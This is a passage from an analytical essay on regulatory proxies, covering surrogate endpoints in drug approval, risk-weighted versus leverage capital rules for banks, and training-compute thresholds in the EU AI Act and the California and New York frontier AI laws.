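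Viral load is well suited as a marker for HIV drugs because the virus causes the disease and the drugs act on the virus, so most of their effect on survival has to go through the marker. If the virus becomes resistant, the viral load rises again. Viral load doesn't capture side effects, so doctors have to watch for them separately. The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, proved less dependable, although it looks almost as closely tied to the disease. In two large trials that ended in 2009, interleukin-2, a drug that makes these cells multiply, raised patients' counts without reducing serious illness or death.

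Alzheimer's disease is a harder case. Patients' brains contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid, and rare inherited mutations that increase amyloid cause the disease early in life. This is good evidence that amyloid has some causal role, but not that removing plaques helps someone who is already ill. Biogen tested an antibody, aducanumab, in two trials of the same design and stopped both in 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. The drug had cleared plaque in both trials, but with more data, a high dose appeared to slow decline by 22% in one and not at all in the other. FDA's outside advisers agreed almost unanimously that the favourable trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, yet the agency approved it in June 2021 on the basis of the reduction in amyloid. Anbil (2026), in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*, attributes some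 of the difficulty to FDA's inexperience with drugs of this kind. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

The next antibody, lecanemab, did better. The FDA approved it on the same marker in January 2023 and on clinical evidence that July. In a trial of about 1,800 people, those on placebo worsened by 1.66 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, and those on lecanemab by 1.21. Supporters expect the gap to widen with time. Critics doubt that a family would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and weigh it against the brain swelling that scans showed in about one in eight treated patients. The trial is decent evidence for lecanemab but much weaker evidence for amyloid as a general surrogate. Verubecestat, a pill that blocks amyloid production, lowered amyloid levels but left patients' thinking no better, or slightly worse. The marker's value depends on how a treatment changes it, as Prentice would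 have expected.

### Accelerated approval and its record

FDA approved aducanumab through accelerated approval, a route it created in 1992. For serious diseases, the agency may approve a drug based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and the manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. The approval becomes a regular one if the trial confirms the benefit, and FDA can withdraw it otherwise.

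Liu and colleagues followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs at least five years after they received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. According to The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years*, 43% had improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials. Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) reports that 41% had not and 15% had no results yet. The FDA had withdrawn 22% from the market. Some of the confirmation was rather circular, because 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval again relied on surrogate measures.

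*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern over a longer period. It covers all 166 accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61% had become regular approvals, 18% had been withdrawn and 20% were still pending. Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions, 34 showed longer survival. This count may understate the benefit, because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which narrows any difference in survival. But switching probably does not explain most of the other 68 trials.

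Conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to enter a trial in which they might get a placebo. Withdrawal was also slow. FDA took two and a half years to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. That was more than four times as long as it had taken to approve the drug, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*.

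Congress responded in December 2022 by allowing FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. FDA must also set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day of approval. Manufacturers report progress about every 180 days, and the U.S. Code requires FDA to publish what they report. If a manufacturer fails to pursue the trial diligently, FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (draft, 2025) states that the agency will generally require a trial to have begun enrolling, have a reasonable completion date, and be making enough progress to meet it. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event such as an outbreak. The guidance was still a draft in May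 2026, according to Anbil, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among its 2026 entries up to 20 October.

FDA does not have to use most of these powers. In 2023 it gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because the treatment made their muscles produce a small version of the protein they lack. According to Anbil, the confirmatory trial then missed its main goal, but in June 2024 FDA converted the approval to a regular one and extended it to patients who could not walk, against the recommendations of three of its own review teams. After two such patients died of liver failure in 2025, the agency removed the extension.

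The special duty to confirm a benefit also does not apply to regular approvals based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approvals that used surrogates to extend a drug to new uses made up most of the FDA's adult cancer drug approvals over the past two decades, according to RAPS's July 2026 report *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

### What early access bought

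Naci and colleagues estimated what patients gained from early access to cancer drugs. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, received such drugs while the approvals were still provisional. The researchers credit this access with some 76,000 additional years of life, at a cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the benefit, and more than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. The estimates come from a model that extrapolates from trial results, but the gain is too large to dismiss. A regulator who had refused every uncertain surrogate would have spared patients many ineffective drugs, but would also have delayed the three approvals that provided most of the benefit.

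It is less clear whether better knowledge of the body would have avoided the bad surrogates. Philosophers of medicine usually treat the arrhythmia trial as proof that statistical evidence beats reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that the philosopher Bennett Holman disagrees, regarding the episode as a case of massive bias from industry sponsorship and so as poor grounds for ranking one kind of evidence above the other. He has a point about the history, since manufacturers had every reason to promote a marker on which their drugs did well. But the theory about extra beats was also incomplete, and honest researchers could easily have missed the gap. It described one way the drugs could affect survival and left out another. A complete account of the heart would have included both, but nobody had one. Comparison with a placebo group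 exposed the error in less than two years, though it did not explain it.

Outcome data are limited too, because they cover only the patients in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from recent heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. To judge which other patients a result applies to, a doctor has to know something about why it occurred. The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 on proof of effectiveness gives such knowledge a supporting role. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), a manufacturer may rely on one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can include biological information about how the drug works. The trial is still compulsory, but its endpoint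 can be a surrogate.

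## Bank capital: risk models against a simple ratio

Bank regulators want banks to survive heavy losses without public money. They cannot run a trial to find out in advance which banks would, and large banks mostly fail together, in crises that may be decades apart. Regulators therefore rely on measures of a bank's *capital*, the funding it gets from shareholders and does not have to repay.

Suppose a bank has lent out 100, using 95 from depositors and 5 from shareholders, which is its capital. If it loses 4 on bad loans, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the bank can still repay every depositor, but if it loses 6, it can't repay them all. More capital makes a bank safer, but shareholders often prefer less, because deposit insurance and the hope of a rescue shift part of any large loss onto other people.

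### Two ratios

The cruder measure is the *leverage ratio*:

leverage ratio = capital / total exposure.

Exposure is roughly everything the bank has lent or invested, and a government bond counts as much as a loan to a failing restaurant. The *risk-weighted ratio* multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects how risky it is:

risk-weighted ratio = capital / sum of (weight × amount).

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, introduced risk weights internationally in 1988. Its first agreement, Basel I, had five weights, from 0 to 100%, and required capital of 8% of the weighted total. Loans in the same category had the same weight, so a bank could earn more by choosing riskier ones without needing extra capital.

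Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to stop this by letting large banks calculate the weights for their loans with their own statistical models, subject to a supervisor's approval. The most important input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula set by the Committee turns this probability into a weight, and a given increase in the probability raises the weight most for the safest borrowers. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives an example in which an increase in the probability from 0.38% to 0.54% raises the capital required for an unsecured loan of 100 from 5.19 to 6.09.

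These models are far less complete than a full semantic model of a bank but far more detailed than a single ratio. Haldane and Madouros (*The dog and the frisbee*, 2012) guess that a large bank must estimate thousands of parameters to model its loans, and several million once its trading is included.

The two ratios can produce very different results. This comparison uses a risk-weighted requirement of 8% and a leverage requirement of 3%, the minimum Basel III later set.

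| Assets of 100 | Risk weight | Capital, risk-weighted rule | Capital, leverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 15% | 1.2 | 3 |
| Risky business loans | 100% | 8 | 3 |

Under the risk-weighted rule alone, a bank can hold 100 of mortgages with 1.2 of capital, so a loss of 1.2% on the mortgages would wipe out that capital. This is fine if the risk weight is right and such losses are extremely rare, but it leaves almost no margin if the model underestimates the risk. The leverage rule requires 3 of capital regardless of the model's estimate, but it requires the same 3 for the risky loans, which need much more.

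Each rule also changes what banks want to hold. If the mortgages earn 0.6 a year after costs and the risky loans earn 1.5 in a good year, switching from mortgages to risky loans under the leverage rule alone raises the shareholders' return from 20% to 50%. Under the risk-weighted rule, the same switch lowers it from 50% to about 19%. The risk-weighted rule therefore draws banks towards assets with low weights, including those whose weights are low by mistake. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low weights for securities backed by home loans made them so popular with banks that they became a danger to the whole system.

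### Which ratio predicted failure in 2008

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros compared the two ratios for about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of these banks failed, meaning they went into resolution (a managed winding-up or restructuring) or needed government intervention. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the failed and surviving banks, but leverage ratios had been significantly lower at the failed banks, by 1.2 percentage points on average. In a regression with the leverage ratio alone, each additional percentage point was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure.

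The comparison is good evidence against relying on the risk-weighted ratio, but weaker evidence against internal models. Basel II came into use only from 2007. At the end of 2006, banks could use their own models for trading risk, as the Committee had allowed since 1996, but the weights on their loans were mostly the coarse ones from Basel I. We therefore can't infer much from the comparison about how well Basel II's credit models would have done.

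The result also reversed among smaller banks. In a sample of about 8,500 American banks, of which 442 failed, a low risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but a low leverage ratio did not. When Haldane and Madouros included both ratios in one regression, a higher leverage ratio was associated with more failures. This makes sense because, if two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must have riskier assets, at least according to the weights. So the weights, though crude, contained information about these banks' risk of failure.

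Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Alternatively, the risk of a small regional bank's loans may be easier to assess than the risk of a global bank's holdings.

### The case for simple rules

The title of Haldane and Madouros's speech refers to how a dog catches a frisbee. A physicist could write equations for wind speed and rotation, but the dog runs so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argue that regulators should also prefer simple rules, because finance involves *uncertainty* as well as risk. Under risk, the probabilities are known, as in a casino, so detailed calculation helps. Under uncertainty they are unknown, and a detailed model has to estimate them from a short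 and perhaps unrepresentative historical record.

The statistical part of the argument is about overfitting. Apart from noise that no model could predict,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's forecasts are off on average, and variance is how much they would change if someone fitted the model to a different sample. A simple model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 0.5 has an error of 1.5. A correct model has no bias, but if it has many parameters and little data, its variance might be 4, and it will forecast worse.

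One study simulated share prices from a known process and forecast their volatility with models of different complexity, to see how much data a correct model needs. With less than about two years of daily data, a simpler model beat the correct one. The correct model needed more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, before it did better than a much simpler one. Banks typically fitted credit models to 20 or 30 years of data and trading models to less than five.

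The results were similar for real banks. A model that predicted American bank failures from five standard indicators, fitted to a random sample of 100 banks, did worse on other banks than any one of the indicators alone, and worse than assigning every bank the same probability of failure. With a sample of 1,000, it did better than the uniform probability but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

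These experiments support simpler models, but not necessarily the leverage ratio. The best single indicator in the last experiment was a measure of liquidity, and capital was only one of the other four. The dog is also a questionable guide, because its rule doesn't affect the frisbee's flight, whereas a bank may well change its assets to exploit a regulator's rule. And if banks' risk estimates are nearly all too low, overfitting can't be the only cause, because by itself it would make some estimates too high and others too low.

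### What German banks reported

Behn and colleagues had unusually good data for checking this. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 chose to use their own models when Basel II took effect in 2007. These banks had to move their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, then, two of them could be lending to the same company while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both were estimating the probability that the company would default within a year, whatever the terms of their loans, so their estimates should have been about the same.

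Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimate for loans whose estimates were used this way was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. The recession can't explain the shortfall, because the same banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules were about right or slightly too pessimistic.

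The errors were worst for the borrowers that banks rated safest, where the formula is steepest and a low estimate saves most capital.

| Reported probability of default | Capital per 100 of unsecured loans, using reported estimates | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The regressional form of Goodhart's law would produce some of the gap in the top row even if every bank were honest. But chance errors would make the estimates in the bottom row too high, and those estimates were also too low. In total, Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than the rules required.

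Two further findings suggest that incentives were responsible. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities for the same company in the same year. And banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower reported risk, which suggests that their loan officers knew better. (The interest rates come from a much smaller set of loans, and the researchers had to infer them from companies' accounts.)

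Most of the error came from loans made after a portfolio moved to the new rules. The estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when it moved, so the cause was probably not outright fraud. Some of the error may be a winner's curse, in which a company borrows from whichever bank's model happens to be most optimistic about it. Behn and colleagues accept this possibility but think the interest rates count against it as the main explanation. They think the most natural reading is that the banks used their discretion deliberately, an adversarial Goodhart failure. Supervisors had trouble noticing the problem because they examined models one at a time and did not see the interest rates.

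A better model would not have solved this problem, because the regulated banks supplied the estimates. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved it either, since banks would have looked for borrowers whose risk those models underestimated.

### Using both

The obvious objection to abolishing risk weights is that a leverage ratio on its own gives banks an incentive to switch from mortgages to risky loans, as in the example above. Haldane and Madouros accept this objection, and they recommend putting the two measures on a more equal footing, although they think the leverage ratio predicts better for the largest banks.

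*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), a later Bank of England study, finds that simple methods *sometimes* beat complex ones for setting capital requirements, especially when data are scarce or when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. It also finds that simple indicators were often better than complex ones at predicting which banks failed in the crisis. The study is fuller than the 2012 comparison of large banks but does not independently confirm it, because two of its authors, Gerd Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia, had supplied the preliminary research for that comparison. It still gives a usable rule of thumb that detailed weights are most trustworthy for large numbers of similar loans with a long record of defaults, and least trustworthy for rare or novel risks.

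Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the financial crisis, kept the risk models and added a 3% leverage ratio. A bank has to satisfy both rules, so the stricter one determines how much capital it needs. If the risk-weighted requirement is 8%, the two rules are equally strict when the average risk weight is 37.5%. The leverage ratio is stricter below that average, which limits the damage from risk weights that are too low. Above it, the risk-weighted requirement is stricter, so a bank that takes more risk needs more capital.

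Banks still have some room for gaming when both rules apply. The leverage ratio requires the bank with 100 of mortgages to hold 3 of capital. The bank can exchange about 26 of those mortgages for risky loans before its average risk weight reaches 37.5% and it needs more capital. Under the leverage ratio alone, it could exchange all 100 without needing more. The protection also depends on the level of the ratio. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis, and that a ratio of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms.

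In 2017 the Basel Committee added an *output floor*, which limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted total with its models and again with the Committee's standard weights, and the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard weight for the mortgages is 30%, the floor raises their effective weight from 15% to 21.75%, and the capital required under the risk-weighted rule from 1.2 to 1.74. A bank that held only these mortgages would still need 3 under the leverage ratio. The floor matters more for a bank with a mixture of assets, whose average weight is high enough that the risk-weighted rule requires more capital than the leverage ratio does.

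### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, American regulators proposed removing banks' own models from the capital calculation for loans instead of setting a floor on the models' results. The largest US banks currently calculate their requirements twice, once with fixed weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. The proposal would replace this with a single calculation using more detailed standard weights, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. Banks could still use models for some trading risks, and the leverage requirement would remain, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

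This is close to what Haldane and Madouros advised about models, but they also wanted higher leverage requirements. The American package would lower the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 4.8%. In November 2025 the regulators had also reduced the extra leverage requirement for these banks, arguing that a binding leverage ratio discourages them from holding safe assets such as government bonds. One Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr, voted against the 2026 proposals. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete them.

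The European Union kept the models and in January 2025 began phasing in the output floor, which started at 50% and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. European regulators mostly want to simplify the rest of the system. In June 2026 the European Banking Authority recommended keeping the risk-based requirements. It also recommended changing the additional leverage requirement that supervisors can impose on individual banks, which would become a buffer (Cyprus Mail, *EBA reveals comprehensive plan to simplify EU banking capital framework*, 2026).

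The floor itself is in more doubt. After the United States announced that it would not adopt the floor, the European Commission promised in July 2026 to propose reforms. The Business Times' *Europe seeking 'balance' in review of capital rule ditched by US* reports that the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, played down the prospect of abolishing the floor and hinted at temporary changes. The European Central Bank's supervisors support it. Draft laws are due in the first quarter of 2027.

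Albuquerque argues that the output floor is especially hard on Europe, where many companies have no credit rating and depend on bank loans. The standard risk weight for an unrated company is generally 100%, however sound the company is, while a bank's model may give it a much lower one. Until the end of 2032, EU law therefore lets banks use a 65% weight in the floor calculation for unrated companies whose estimated probability of default is no more than 0.5%. According to *Rewriting the output floor* (2026), making this temporary relief permanent would cut capital requirements more by 2033 than any other option for reform.

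The commissioner is right that a flat 100% is too high for many of these companies. But almost none of the companies in the German study had a credit rating either, and the banks' estimates were least accurate for those they judged safest. Supervisors have since made banks correct many of their models, so the errors may now be smaller, but the relief still depends on the banks' own estimates for the kind of borrower they estimated least accurately.

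## AI laws that count training compute

When legislators set out to regulate the most capable AI models in 2023, the disasters they feared, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, had not happened. They therefore had no record to check risk estimates against, whereas bank supervisors could compare a bank model's estimates with years of defaults. Tests for dangerous abilities were also primitive, so the legislators settled on a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

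Developers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because they have to plan large training runs and allocate the compute in advance. The EU's AI Act makes this point in a passage of its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Large runs are also hard to hide, since they occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and someone has to buy, house and power those chips.

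Most importantly, models trained with more compute tended to be more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how "scaling laws" let companies forecast a model's pretraining loss from its training compute and data, and how lower loss went with better performance on useful tasks. A rule that counted compute would therefore apply to a few rich companies and almost no one else.

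### Estimating a model's compute

A language model reads its training text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard network performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
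|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The formula counts only the parameters that the network uses for each token, and many recent models use a small fraction of their parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token needs only 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens.

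Someone who doesn't know the size of the model can start from the hardware instead:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Running at 40% of that rate, 16,000 of these chips would take about 66 days to train the model in the second row.

The European Commission accepts either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and allows an error of 30%. A provider who reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. This error matters little when models differ in compute by factors of ten or a hundred. Deciding which compute to count is harder, and the laws differ on it.

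### The rules at the end of 2026

The AI Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

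Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception to the presumption. According to the guidelines, this argument must be about the model's capabilities. Safeguards don't count because they don't remove those capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its training data, benchmark results and number of users.

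The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, left the threshold at 10^25. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a week later, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

American law started with a higher threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, but California and New York have since put the same threshold into statutes.

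California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broad, general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A *large* frontier developer, whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident.

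New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

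| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Role of the threshold | Presumption | Definition | Definition |
| Later training by the developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A capable model below the threshold | Commission can designate it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company test | None | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |

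Federal law could still displace the two state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #172* reports that the White House was still seeking a moratorium on state laws in June 2026. That summer, the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White described New York's law as in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a law displacing either one.

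### The argument in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, and that no other available measure combined these advantages. But they defended it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards the model needs.

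Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, challenged this reasoning in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She expected the thresholds to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. Small models kept outperforming much larger ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. A year later, Llama 3 8B outperformed it with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, using about a fifth of the compute by the formula above.

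Heim and Koessler accepted that regulators would have to update the thresholds and add other measures. Hooker similarly proposed thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other indicators of risk. They disagreed mainly about how fast compute would lose its value as a guide, and developments over the next two years supported Hooker's view.

### What weakened the link

Better data, network designs and training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate had held for the three years after the EU settled on its threshold in late 2023, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations then would take

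10^25 / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^22

now. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as a rough lower limit for calling a model general-purpose at all, so this one would fall below even that. Estimates of this kind are uncertain, and three years is a long time to extrapolate. At a threefold gain each year the figure would be 3.7 × 10^23, which is still only a twenty-seventh of the threshold.

*Distillation* widens the gap. A developer trains a large model, the teacher, and then uses its outputs to train a smaller student that keeps much of the teacher's ability. Suppose the teacher is the trillion-parameter model in the first table and the student is the 70-billion-parameter one. Under the guidelines, the student's total excludes the compute that trained the teacher but includes the compute the teacher uses to write training text for the student, unless that text is public. Generating a token takes about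 two operations per parameter, so a trillion tokens add 2 × 10^24. This brings the student's total to 8.3 × 10^24, which is below every threshold, even though the teacher is above them all.

The state laws have the same gap. New York's original bill, as published by the State Senate, defined "knowledge distillation" and covered some models made that way. Amending the act to align the two states' laws made compliance easier, but it removed this provision, the only one in New York's bill that addressed the gap.

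All three laws do count reinforcement learning. California and New York add up the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company spends 4 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, releases the model, and then spends another 4 × 10^25 on an improved version. The first release, at 7 × 10^25, is below the American threshold, and the second, at 1.1 × 10^26, is above it. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by moving compute from one stage of training to another.

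An operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one spent on pretraining, which would be a problem for laws that count total operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models that work through a problem before they answer. The timing is consistent with the new methods getting more capability from each operation, but it doesn't prove that they caused the speedup.

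None of the laws count the compute used when users run a model. This compute can determine whether the model solves a hard problem, even though it is negligible next to training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters, for example, performs about 2 × 10^18 operations when it writes ten million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on this compute changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Two customers using the same model, with the same training compute, can therefore have systems of quite different ability.

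Caputo predicted most of these difficulties early in 2025. He thought pretraining might be reaching a limit, as companies ran short of good text and reported disappointing results from their largest runs. If progress continued by other methods, more companies would reach the frontier, and authorities could no longer rely on knowing the few that mattered. He also expected the EU's presumption to matter more than the word implies, because it is the only part of the test with a definite cutoff. He thought the Act's term "cumulative" would have to be read quite broadly to cover compute used in the new methods. The Commission's guidelines, published later that year, did read it broadly, counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and for privately generating training text.

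His premise about pretraining has held up less well than his advice. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved quickly since. This faster progress doesn't justify the thresholds. In the same post, an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, says a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

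### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The post was mainly about a different proxy, pretraining loss, but it also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many used far fewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported.

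This is the clearest evidence so far that the American threshold is in the wrong place. If Anthropic's totals include everything that California counts, most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" in California, and will not be in New York. Anthropic may well remain a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far above $500 million and a single model over the threshold is enough. But almost every duty in the two laws, including the required plan and the safety reports, concerns a developer's frontier models. California only encourages developers to report incidents that involve other models.

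The immediate loss may be small, because Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. If its plan for managing risk also covers smaller models, the law may still constrain it somewhat, because it forbids large frontier developers to make false statements about whether they follow their plans. The weakness would matter more if a company did only what the law requires.

European law works better here. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above its threshold of 10^25, and one that advanced the frontier has high-impact capabilities by definition, however little compute it used. But according to the guidelines, a provider has to notify the Commission only after crossing a compute threshold, at least until the Commission adopts further criteria. The Commission therefore has to find and designate a leading model below 10^25 itself.

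Kaplan's post also weakens one of the original arguments for counting compute, that outsiders can verify it. He wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had usually been too high. An inspector with access to a company's records could make a more accurate estimate, but neither state has set up routine audits of training runs.

There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. Developers have reason to make training cheaper even without regulation, so the proxy could fail without anyone gaming it, much as ordinary technical progress overtook the old American definition of a supercomputer. Developers may still game it later, since one planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations would now lose very little by stopping at 0.99 × 10^26.

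### Moving the threshold

European governments and companies mostly want a higher threshold. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany pushed for an increase to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold outdated and complained that the Digital Omnibus would not raise it.

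LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although tens of models were about to pass 10^25. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which gives it considerable discretion.

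Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The Act's definition implies that the aim is to single out the most advanced models of the day, and 10^25 is too low for that once dozens of ordinary models exceed it. But if the aim is to catch any model that could help someone make a weapon, falling training costs make 10^25 too high, since the danger doesn't shrink when other models improve. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cause problems even for the first aim. It would remove the presumption from many weaker models but also, given Anthropic's disclosure, from some that led the field in 2026.

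Legislators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps tracking a fixed level of capability. Starting at 10^26 operations and falling sixfold a year, it would reach 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and about 7.7 × 10^22 after four. In its guidelines, the Commission calculates almost the same amount, 7.5 × 10^22, for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. If the efficiency estimate is right, a new model trained with that much compute four years from now would be as capable as today's largest, so the threshold would still track capability, but the rule would cover far more developers than any agency could supervise.

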